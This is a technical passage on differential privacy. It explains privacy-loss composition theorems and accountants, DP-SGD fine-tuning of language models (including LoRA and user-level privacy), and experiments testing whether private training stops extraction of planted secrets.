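The simplest bound adds up the worst cases. If the mechanisms satisfy pure differential privacy with ε₁, …, ε_k, each ratio is at most e^(ε_j) for every possible output. The product of the ratios is at most e^(ε₁+…+ε_k), so the joint guarantee is the sum of the ε values. The δ values also add, so k mechanisms that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are jointly (kε, kδ)-differentially private.

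For pure differential privacy, this rule gives the best possible general bound, but the privacy loss rarely reaches it. Suppose the firm asks its customers a more cautious version of the password question once a day for 100 days, with ε = 0.1, so that each customer gives her true answer with probability 52.5%, using fresh randomness every time. Basic composition gives a total of ε = 10, which allows some sequence of replies to be about 22,000 times as likely under one true answer as under the other. A customer's privacy loss reaches 10 only if all 100 of her replies are truthful, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸.

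### Why the total can grow with the square root

In the cautious survey, a truthful reply has a privacy loss of 0.1 and a false one has a loss of −0.1. The two are almost equally common, so their losses nearly cancel, and the average loss per reply is only 0.005. Over 100 days, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. The total very rarely exceeds 4 or 5, and a small δ lets the analysis ignore the cases where it does.

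Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) proved in *Boosting and Differential Privacy* that this near-cancellation occurs for any ε-differentially private mechanism. The average loss is on the order of ε², which is far below ε when ε is small. This happens because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one under both datasets, so if some outputs are more likely under S, others must be more likely under S′, and those have negative losses.

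Their advanced composition theorem says that k mechanisms, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, are jointly (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private for any δ′ > 0, where

ε′ = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + kε·(e^ε − 1).

The first term covers the random spread of the total loss, which grows with √k. The second covers the drift, which grows with k but is tiny when ε is small. Steinke presents a later analysis that reduces the drift term to kε²/2. For the 100 survey replies, with δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the original formula gives ε′ ≈ 5.9 and the later one gives 5.3, compared with 10 from basic composition.

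The sharper formula gives a smaller total than basic composition only when there are many mechanisms with small ε. At δ′ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.1, it needs at least 26 mechanisms. At ε = 1 it needs 93, and at ε = 2 or more no number is enough, because the drift alone is at least as large as the basic total. A firm that makes a dozen releases with ε = 1 each therefore gains nothing from this theorem and has to report ε = 12.

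### The exact worst case

Advanced composition gives an upper bound on total privacy loss, and for several years nobody knew how loose it was. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact bound for k mechanisms with the same ε and δ.

The proof replaces every possible mechanism with a single worst one. With probability δ, this mechanism reveals which dataset it used. Otherwise it works like the password survey and outputs the right dataset with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For any two neighbouring datasets, post-processing the worst mechanism's output can reproduce the output of any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism. So k such mechanisms together can't leak more than k copies of the worst one.

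The total loss of those copies is easy to work out. Unless one of them reveals everything, it depends only on ℓ, the number of copies that name the right dataset, and ℓ follows a binomial distribution. The joint guarantee (ε′, δ′) holds for all such mechanisms if and only if

(1 + e^ε)^(−k) · Σ C(k, ℓ) · max(0, e^(ℓε) − e^(ε′+(k−ℓ)ε)) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ′)/(1 − δ)^k,

where the sum runs over ℓ from 0 to k and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ copies out of k. For the 100 survey replies, this gives ε′ ≈ 4.3 at δ′ = 10⁻⁵. Since the survey is itself the worst mechanism for its ε, no analysis can lower that figure.

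Kairouz and colleagues show that ordinary noisy counts reach the same worst case as surveys when the noise comes from the two-sided geometric distribution, a common choice for whole numbers.

Real systems usually combine mechanisms with different parameters, which makes the exact calculation much harder. The total loss from 100 equal mechanisms can take only 101 values, but if each mechanism has a different ε it can take up to 2¹⁰⁰, one for each possible set of mechanisms whose output points to the right dataset. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Murtagh and Vadhan, 2015) extends the exact formula to this case and proves that computing it is #P-complete. A fast exact method would therefore also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula, which computer scientists consider extremely unlikely. The problem is just as hard when every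 δ is zero and the ε values sum to a small constant.

This is only a small obstacle in practice. Murtagh and Vadhan also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the answer as closely as desired, and built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish. In their tests with equal parameters, the optimal theorem gave an ε 30–40% lower than the 2010 formula did.

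### Keeping more than ε and δ

The optimal composition theorem gives the tightest guarantee possible from each mechanism's ε and δ alone. A firm usually knows more, such as that the noise is Gaussian, and better accounting methods use this information.

Gaussian noise is the simplest case. If a noisy count satisfies μ-GDP, its worst-case privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 and variance μ². When independent normal losses are added, the total is also normal, and their means and variances add. So the squares of the μ values add, and mechanisms with μ₁ and μ₂ are jointly √(μ₁² + μ₂²)-GDP. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) notes that the rule extends to any number of mechanisms. The rule applies to every μ-GDP mechanism, even if its noise is not Gaussian.

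Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, extends this reasoning to losses that are not normal but have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0, the average of e^(tZ) is at most e^(t(t+1)ρ). A normal loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ meets this bound exactly, so a Gaussian mechanism with parameter μ has ρ = μ²/2. The ρ values add under composition, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. At the end, the firm can convert the total into an (ε, δ) pair with

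ε = ρ + 2·√(ρ·ln(1/δ)).

zCDP also gives a short proof of the sharper form of advanced composition. Any ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2, so k of them together satisfy it with ρ = kε²/2. The conversion formula then gives kε²/2 + ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ)).

A mechanism that works on a small random sample of the data, as private training does, satisfies the zCDP condition only for moderate values of t. Rényi differential privacy therefore sets a separate bound for each value of t. A mechanism satisfies it at order α > 1 with parameter r if the average of e^((α−1)Z) is at most e^((α−1)r). When several mechanisms are used, their r values at the same order add. The firm can keep totals for many orders and, at the end, choose the order that gives the smallest ε. A ρ-zCDP guarantee is the special case in which r = αρ at every order.

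All these methods summarise the distribution of the privacy loss in one or more numbers, and converting those numbers to ε and δ usually loosens the bound. Numerical accountants keep the whole distribution. They divide the range of possible losses into a fine grid and store a probability for each point, rounding so that the final figure is still an upper bound. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions, which the fast Fourier transform can compute quickly. Researchers found that, for identical mechanisms, this method gave tighter bounds than Rényi accounting. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) then extended it to different mechanisms and showed how to choose the grid for a desired accuracy.

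A finer grid is more accurate but slower. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) deals with training in which each example takes part in randomly chosen steps. Halving the error made the earlier method take about four times as long, but it makes the new method take about 1.4 times as long. Finding the noise level for a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁶) now takes at most a few minutes on one laptop core instead of several hours.

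Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem for privacy that offers a shortcut without a grid. When many mechanisms each leak very little, their joint trade-off function approaches that of a single μ-GDP guarantee. In the survey example, 100 replies with ε = 0.1 have almost the same total loss as one Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1. But this approximation is not automatically a guarantee, because, as Steinke points out, the theorem's standard error bound for k mechanisms would add a term of order 1/√k to δ. Even for 10,000 mechanisms that is about 0.01, far too large for a δ that should be near 10⁻⁵. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes one remedy, the saddle-point accountant, which gives precise bounds by reweighting the loss distribution before applying the central limit theorem.

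### One hundred noisy counts

Suppose the firm publishes 100 counts from the same tickets and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 to each. One ticket can change every count by 1, so each count has μ = 0.1 and, on its own, ε ≈ 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The next table gives the total ε for all 100 counts at the same δ, depending on what the firm recorded about each one.

| Record for each count | Rule | Total ε |
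|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.447, δ = 10⁻⁷ | Basic composition | 45 |
| ε = 0.461, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Advanced composition, sharper form | 33 |
| ε = 0.461, δ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Optimal theorem | 29 |
| ρ = 0.005 | zCDP | 5.3 |
| μ = 0.1 | GDP | 4.4 |

The (ε, δ) pairs in the first three rows describe the same noise. Each δ is smaller than 10⁻⁵ because the δ values add up over 100 counts. The 2010 version of advanced composition would give a total ε of 50, which is worse than basic composition. A tighter conversion lowers the total ε for zCDP to 4.7.

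The GDP total is exact. The squares of 100 values of 0.1 sum to 1, so together the counts satisfy GDP with μ = 1. The optimal theorem still gives 29 because the recorded pairs are also consistent with mechanisms that leak much more.

Suppose these 100 releases were computed from the ticket with the ten-digit recovery code. A total of ε = 29 or more would not rule out near-certain extraction, while μ = 1 still limits the probability of extraction to the 4 × 10⁻⁸ given earlier. The mechanisms and the noise are the same in both cases, so a firm that records only ε and δ for each release may be unable to prove most of the protection it could have proved otherwise.

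Better accounting can't bring the total below 4.4, because an attacker can learn this much. If all 100 counts answer the same question, he can average them, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1. He then learns as much as he would from a single count published with a tenth of the noise. The rise from μ = 0.1 to μ = 1 is therefore real leakage, while the difference between 45 and 4.4 comes only from the accounting.

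Changing the mechanism cannot avoid accumulation entirely either. Steinke proves a lower bound on the error of any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism that estimates k yes-or-no characteristics of a group of people. When k is large and δ is small compared with one divided by the number of people, the typical error per answer must grow at least in proportion to √k, until the answers are too inaccurate to be much use. Like membership inference, the proof relies on the idea that accurate answers to enough questions must correlate with the individual records behind them.

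### When the data do not overlap

All the totals so far assume that every mechanism uses the same data. Suppose instead that every ticket concerns exactly one of 50 products, and the firm publishes a noisy refund count for each product with ε = 0.1. Adding or removing one ticket changes only one of the counts, and the other 49 have a privacy loss of zero, so the total is 0.1 instead of 5. This rule is called parallel composition, and it says that when mechanisms use disjoint parts of the data, the joint ε is the largest of the separate values.

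The rule holds only under three conditions. First, the part a record falls into must depend only on that record. If the firm sorted its tickets by length and cut the list into 50 equal parts, one new ticket could shift others across the boundaries and change many parts.

All of a privacy unit's data must also lie within one part. If the unit is a customer and she has written about three products, three counts depend on her, and their losses add as usual. *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition* (2022) describes a case where a single change can affect 730 databases, so the bound from parallel composition is 730 times the largest ε. Advanced composition typically gives a much tighter bound in that case.

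Finally, neighbouring datasets must be defined as differing by the addition or removal of one unit. Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023) show in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* that the rule can fail when neighbours differ by replacing a record, because the old version may belong to one part and the new version to another. For example, if neighbouring datasets always have the same size, a mechanism that publishes the exact number of records is perfectly private. But if the firm applies it to each product separately, replacing a router ticket with a phone ticket changes two of the published numbers, so no finite ε holds for the combined release.

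The problem is milder if each mechanism also has a guarantee for adding or removing a record. The total is then at most twice the largest ε, the same factor of two that *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives for a single mechanism. For μ-GDP mechanisms, the bound is √2 times the largest μ, because the removal and the addition affect separate mechanisms with independent noise.

When mechanisms use partly overlapping data, general theorems by Guerra-Balboa and colleagues can give a smaller total privacy loss than adding the losses of all the mechanisms. For pure differential privacy with neighbouring datasets that differ by one added or removed record, the ε values of the mechanisms that use each record are summed, and the largest of these sums is the total.

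### What "adaptive" covers

The standard composition theorems allow an analyst to choose each question based on earlier answers, as someone who sees a surprising count probably will. Dwork and colleagues model this as a game in which an attacker sees all the earlier outputs before choosing two neighbouring datasets and a mechanism in each round. One dataset might contain Bob's real record and the other junk in its place. The mechanisms either all run on the first dataset of their pair or all run on the second, and the attacker tries to work out which. The datasets can change completely between rounds, so the theorems also cover a person whose data appear in unrelated releases by different organisations.

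The basic, advanced and optimal composition theorems all hold in this game, as do the composition rules for zCDP and GDP. Adaptivity doesn't raise the worst-case total privacy loss, because the mechanisms that reach Kairouz and colleagues' optimal bound don't use each other's outputs.

However, the mechanisms may depend on each other only through their outputs. Each needs fresh randomness, because if two counts shared the same noise, subtracting one from the other would give the exact difference between the true counts. Each must also meet its own guarantee whatever the earlier outputs were. The theorem does not cover an analyst who chooses her next question by reading the raw tickets, because her choice uses private data without the protection of any mechanism.

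The standard theorems also assume that the privacy parameters are fixed in advance. In Murtagh and Vadhan's version of the game, the list (ε₁, δ₁), …, (ε_k, δ_k) is an input, and the attacker has to choose mechanisms that satisfy it. An analyst may therefore use Monday's result to choose what to count on Tuesday, but not to choose how much noise to add or whether to continue beyond the k releases she planned. Choosing parameters along the way requires separate theorems.

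Private training relies on adaptive composition at every step, because each update starts from the weights that the earlier updates produced.

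## How is a language model fine-tuned with differential privacy?

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. DP-SGD also limits how much any single example can contribute to a step, then adds random noise. Researchers at Google adapted the method to deep networks in 2016.

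### One training step

For each example in a batch, the program computes a gradient, a list with one number per trainable weight. Each number measures how fast the model's loss on that example changes as the weight changes. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, set out the algorithm, which looks like this for n examples, T steps and a learning rate η:

```
start with the weights θ of the existing model
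repeat T times:
    put each example into the batch with probability q
    for each example i in the batch:
        g_i ← gradient of the loss on example i
        g_i ← g_i × min(1, C / length of g_i)
    G ← sum of all g_i
    add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every number in G
    θ ← θ − η × G / (q × n)
output θ
```

The fourth line inside the loop is the clipping step. If a gradient is longer than the clipping norm C, the program shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. The ticket with the ten-digit recovery code may well have a long gradient, because the model predicts random digits badly. Clipping limits how far that one ticket can push the weights, because adding or removing it changes the sum G by at most C.

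The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so only the direction in which the ticket moves the sum helps an attacker. Along that direction, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most C apart, which is the same problem as the noisy refund count. If the attacker knew that the ticket was eligible for this batch and no other, the step would satisfy μ-GDP with μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ. Because C cancels out, a smaller clipping norm does not by itself give more privacy. The clipping norm still affects learning, because a large C adds a lot of noise and a very small C discards much of the information in the gradients.

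The last line of the loop divides by the expected batch size, q × n, because the actual batch size could leak private information, as *Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) points out. Every step after the noise is added is post-processing, so the firm can pass the noisy gradient to a more elaborate optimizer such as Adam, as *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) describes.

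### What random sampling adds

An attacker who studies one step doesn't know whether the ticket was in that batch. Suppose σ = 1 and each ticket enters a batch with probability q = 0.005. If the ticket were always in the batch, an attacker with a 5% false-positive rate could detect it 26% of the time. But the ticket is absent from 99.5% of batches, and the attacker then flags it only at the false-positive rate, so the overall detection rate is at most 0.005 × 26% + 0.995 × 5%, or about 5.1%. This effect is called amplification by sampling. When a step's ε without sampling is small, sampling multiplies it by roughly q. The benefit is weaker when ε is large.

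A privacy accountant turns this into a guarantee for the whole run. Measured in units of C along the ticket's direction, a step's output x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ if the ticket is not in the dataset. If the ticket is in the dataset, the mean is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The privacy loss is therefore

ln(1 − q + q·e^((2x−1)/(2σ²))).

The accountant adds up this loss over all T steps by convolution and finds the ε for the chosen δ. It then repeats the calculation with the two datasets swapped and keeps the larger ε.

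The calculation assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. If the firm releases only the final snapshot, the true leakage may be smaller, but for networks as complex as language models there is no general proof of how much smaller.

### A run with one million tickets

Ponomareva and colleagues give figures for a run with one million examples, an expected batch size of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. One pass over the data, or epoch, takes 200 steps. The next table compares the accountant described above with the older Rényi accountant. The last column shows the guarantee if every ticket had a fixed, known place in each epoch, which would remove the privacy added by random sampling.

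| Epochs | Steps | ε, full loss distribution | ε, Rényi accountant | ε without random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 4.62 | 4.95 | 97 |

Training for a hundred times as many steps raises ε about eightfold when the data is sampled randomly. Without random sampling, 100 epochs would leave almost no privacy guarantee, so it is very important that the training program samples data the way the ε calculation assumes.

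With ε = 4.62 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the chance of extracting the ten-digit code in one guess is at most about one in a million.

The central limit theorem of Dong and colleagues gives a quick estimate of μ for the whole run:

μ ≈ q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For 100 epochs this gives μ ≈ 0.93 and ε ≈ 4.5, close to the accountant's figure. For one epoch it gives ε ≈ 0.37, well below 0.59, so the estimate is useful for planning but not for reporting. Doubling σ to 2, for example, would lower ε for 100 epochs to about 1.7.

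The term e^(1/σ²) grows explosively when σ falls below 1. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, varied only the noise in a small 15-epoch run and obtained these values:

| σ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1,311 | 108 | 30 | 13 | 6 |

A firm usually chooses the ε it wants and has the program search for the σ that achieves it, so it must decide on the number of steps before training begins. In Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025), the software calculates the noise from the planned number of steps and does not allow training beyond them. Stopping early is safe, but the run will have added more noise than it needed.

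The tutorial fine-tunes the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 to summarise chat dialogues. It uses 14,732 examples, an effective batch size of 1,024, three epochs and a privacy target of ε = 4 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. The model scores 0.341 before fine-tuning on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score to 0.512 and private fine-tuning raises it to 0.487, about 85% of the ordinary improvement.

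### Large batches and small adapters

The tutorial's batch contains 7% of its dataset, an unusually large share for ordinary fine-tuning. Large batches help because the amount of noise in the sum of the gradients does not depend on how many gradients it contains. Each number in the average gradient therefore has noise of σC divided by the batch size, so the noise shrinks as the batch grows.

A larger batch also requires a larger σ for the same privacy guarantee, because each ticket is used more often. Räisä and colleagues separated the two sources of randomness in the update, the choice of examples and the added noise. They proved that with very many steps, the required σ becomes proportional to q. The increase in σ then offsets the increase in batch size, so a larger batch no longer reduces the added noise relative to the gradient, though it still reduces the randomness from the choice of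 examples. With fewer steps, a larger batch reduces both.

Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that the reduction in noise tails off at a batch size of around n·√(ε/T). For the 100-epoch run above, that is about 15,000 tickets, three times the batch size in the example, and it would take three times the computation if the firm kept the same number of steps. The batch needn't fit into memory all at once, because the program can add up clipped gradients from many small groups and update the weights only at the end. The tutorial builds each batch of 1,024 from 64 groups of 16.

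Computing a separate gradient for every example still takes a lot of memory and computation when a model has billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. This reduces the memory and computation per example and the number of weights that receive noise (*PrivMedChat*, 2026). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 32 has 262,144 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. The length of the noise vector therefore falls from about 4,096σC to 512σC, while the clipped gradient of one example can still be as long as C.

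*DP-SAPF* (2026) states as a theorem that the standard analysis gives the same (ε, δ) for LoRA as for training all the weights, if C, σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps are the same. A firm that uses LoRA therefore gets a more useful model for the same ε.

Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, proved that the randomness of LoRA's starting matrices does not protect the data without added noise. Some researchers have suggested that it might. LoRA in effect multiplies every row of the gradient by the same random matrix, so an attacker who knows some rows can learn about the matrix from them and use it to examine the rest. For some neighbouring datasets the possible outputs do not overlap, so no finite ε holds for any δ below 1.

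They confirmed this with 2,000 trials on an image classifier. The attacker knew all the training data except one record, which he could design, and detected that record almost perfectly at every LoRA rank from 16 to 512. Other studies have found that LoRA reduces the success of membership inference, but they tested weaker attackers.

Hu and colleagues also proved that when training adds noise, the random projection can make the privacy guarantee stronger than the noise alone would. Standard privacy accounting does not include this gain, and the evidence that the gain allows better models is preliminary.

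### Protecting a customer instead of a ticket

The privacy guarantee covers whatever the software treats as one example when it clips gradients. In language-model training, an example is often a fixed number of tokens, so the sequence length determines how much text is protected as a unit. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the same (ε, δ) means something quite different for sequences of 32 tokens than for sequences of 128. They regard ε up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable, but only if the protected unit is a whole user or each user contributes a single example.

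*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) compares two ways to protect all of a customer's tickets together, once the firm has capped the number of tickets from each customer.

Under example-level sampling, the firm runs DP-SGD on individual tickets as before and adds enough extra noise to cover all the tickets one customer may have. In earlier calculations, ε grew exponentially with the cap on tickets per customer. Ganesh and Charles proved that it grows almost linearly, so this method needs far less noise than people had thought.

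User-level sampling selects customers at random and uses all the permitted tickets from each. The program combines each customer's gradients and clips the result once, so it treats a customer the way the algorithm above treats a single example.

Under both methods, a high cap on examples per user requires more noise for everyone because of a few prolific users, while a low cap discards data. With example-level sampling, setting the cap to the median number of examples per user worked well. With user-level sampling, Ganesh and Charles derived a formula that predicts the total noise and chose the cap that minimised it. Both rules let a firm set the cap without trial runs.

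In experiments that fine-tuned a model with 350 million weights on Stack Overflow posts and news articles, user-level sampling did better than example-level sampling in most cases. Example-level sampling sometimes did better on the news data when the privacy requirement was stricter or computation was limited. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning.

Google's phone keyboard predicts the next word in Spanish with a model that has a user-level guarantee of ε = 8.9, which covers all the data on one device. When Ponomareva and colleagues first surveyed the field, they knew of no other model trained on private data that had launched with a published guarantee, but about twenty more keyboard models followed by 2023. A central server can't sample phones at random because they are not always available, so Google used DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD that does not rely on random sampling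 and whose noise partly cancels out from one step to the next.

### Private training from the start

Private fine-tuning protects the tickets but not the text someone else used to pretrain the model. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that was pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. The small run tabulated above used slightly more noise but had ε = 13. VaultGemma achieves ε = 2 because its dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, so each batch holds only about one in 20,000 of its sequences.

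The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence, which is a narrow unit. The training program packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence may hold several documents or part of one. The program could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate units. For a text that appears in seven sequences, group privacy gives a weaker guarantee, with ε = 14 and δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

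The model is also clearly weaker than a comparable one trained without differential privacy. The table shows percentage scores for answering easy science questions (ARC-E), choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
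| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team describes this as the level that ordinary models had reached about five years earlier.

The team built on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) to choose the batch size and number of steps. Scaling laws predict how a model's loss depends on its size and training. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They described each run by its model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. A privacy accountant can compute that ratio for any ε, dataset size and batch size, so they could predict the results for many combinations of settings without training a model on each.

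One study found that, for the same amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one, because private training makes better use of the computation through larger batches. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Well-chosen settings achieved similar quality with 5 to 100 times less computation than standard ones.

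Beyond a certain point, more computation barely helps unless the dataset or ε also grows. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point is at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million weights. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a model with a billion weights optimally might require data from a billion people and ε near 10. These results are for pretraining and don't show how the scaling laws change for fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model.

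### More factual errors

Average loss can hide damage to a model's factual accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on artificial intelligence and 231 on science that were newer than the model's pretraining data. They had the model write articles on those subjects, and a second language model split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the original article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the original supported.

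| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the accuracy gained from ordinary fine-tuning. On the AI articles, the model with ε = 8 scored slightly below the one without fine-tuning, though that difference may be due to chance. Human raters found the same pattern in a sample of 30 AI subjects. Among the more accurate articles, they judged 51% of the claims correct without privacy and 43% with ε = 16, and the proportion of claims supported by the source fell from 54% to 32%.

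The noise may not explain the whole gap, because the private runs used batches of 4,096 and the non-private ones batches of 8. But Ramesh and colleagues found a plausible mechanism. Private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong names and numbers more likely. The damage was confined to new facts, and knowledge from pretraining survived almost unchanged.

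Private pretraining had a larger effect. VaultGemma scored 43.2% on the AI articles and 39.5% on the science articles, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3. On the science articles it did no better than GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and can't have been trained on the articles. No model trained without differential privacy matches VaultGemma in both size and training data, so the comparison is only approximate.

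A model trained with differential privacy should still learn facts that many records share, but it may need many repetitions. In a test with invented facts, GPT-2 trained without noise could learn a fact that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 60. The threshold will depend on dataset and batch size, so these numbers do not transfer directly to a firm with a million tickets. The firm's assistant could learn from hundreds of tickets that a popular router fails after an update, yet confidently give the wrong fix for a router that only a few customers own.

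## Does one private fine-tuning run stop extraction in practice?

One private fine-tuning run has stopped extraction in most experiments so far. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang extracted nothing from any privately fine-tuned model, even when they had repeated a secret so often that the formal guarantee no longer covered it. But other researchers have found leakage after private training, and the tools for measuring it in language models are still weak.

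### Secrets repeated up to fifty times

Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models with one to two billion parameters, including the privately pretrained VaultGemma. The training data held 75,000 ordinary examples of sorting news by topic, judging how two sentences relate, and listing the personal details in a text. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each with the text that came before it in the original record. Each of these secrets appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training, they prompted each model with the preceding text and counted an extraction if the secret appeared anywhere in the answer.

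Each model was trained in three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at an example-level ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The other settings stayed the same, and every run was repeated with three random seeds. The table shows the share of secrets extracted when the model always output its most likely next token.

| Model | Training | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
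|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 0% | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Clipping only | 0% | 0% | 2% | 39% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 1% | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Clipping only | 0% | 5% | 41% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 83% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |
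| VaultGemma 1B | Clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| All four | DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers a different group of secrets, and some groups could have been easier to learn than others. Gemma 2 was therefore also trained on the same 50 secrets at several frequencies. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy of each secret to 36% with five and 98% with fifty, so repetition itself caused the increase.

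Clipping reduced extraction from two of the models when secrets appeared an intermediate number of times, but made no difference to them at fifty copies. Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping than without it. Private pretraining did not protect the fine-tuning data either, since VaultGemma leaked 46% of the secrets that appeared fifty times in that data.

With DP-SGD, all 9,600 extraction attempts failed (800 secrets in each of 12 trained models). Sampling ten random answers per secret also recovered nothing. But the models became much less accurate, as the next table shows. Scores in the last column include partial credit for incomplete answers.

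| Model | News topics, ordinary → private | Sentence pairs, ordinary → private | Personal details, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 → 77.8 | 78.8 → 47.4 | 98.9 → 78.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 73.8 | 99.3 → 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6 → 74.7 | 74.6 → 58.0 | 96.7 → 74.5 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7 → 47.8 | 54.1 → 32.4 | 96.5 → 63.4 |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so the private VaultGemma did no better than guessing. A model that has learned so little could hardly have memorised phone numbers, so extracting none from it is weak evidence that differential privacy prevents extraction. The poor performance is partly due to the batch size of 64 used in all the runs, which is small for private training.

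A second set of runs is a fairer test because its settings were chosen for each model's accuracy. At ε = 5, Gemma 2 scored 79% on sentence pairs and 96% on personal details, compared with 87% and 99.5% without differential privacy. It still revealed no secrets at 1, 10 or 50 copies, and neither did the other models, at ε = 3, 5 or 8. With ordinary training, Gemma 2 leaked 7% of the secrets that appeared only once in its training data. Gemma 3 leaked about 30%, though that figure varied widely between seeds. These single-copy results are the most relevant to the customer whose recovery code appears in one ticket.

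Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They planted about 90 copies of an eight-character code, which made up 0.25% of the training examples. With full fine-tuning and no differential privacy, the model memorised the code completely. Private training sharply reduced memorisation even with a large ε, and lowering ε further made little difference to membership inference.

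### Fifty copies under a guarantee for one

The guarantee in Noor and colleagues' experiment covers one training example, so a secret that appears in several examples gets only the weaker guarantee of group privacy. For a random ten-digit number, ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limit the chance of extraction in one guess to about 0.15% with two copies and 22% with three. With four copies, the group's δ exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance of extraction.

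The Gaussian curve that matches this pair has μ of about 1.1, and its guarantee weakens more slowly as copies are added. The upper bound on the probability of extraction is 22% at five copies and practically 100% at ten. Under either calculation, extraction could be certain at fifty copies, but nobody extracted anything.

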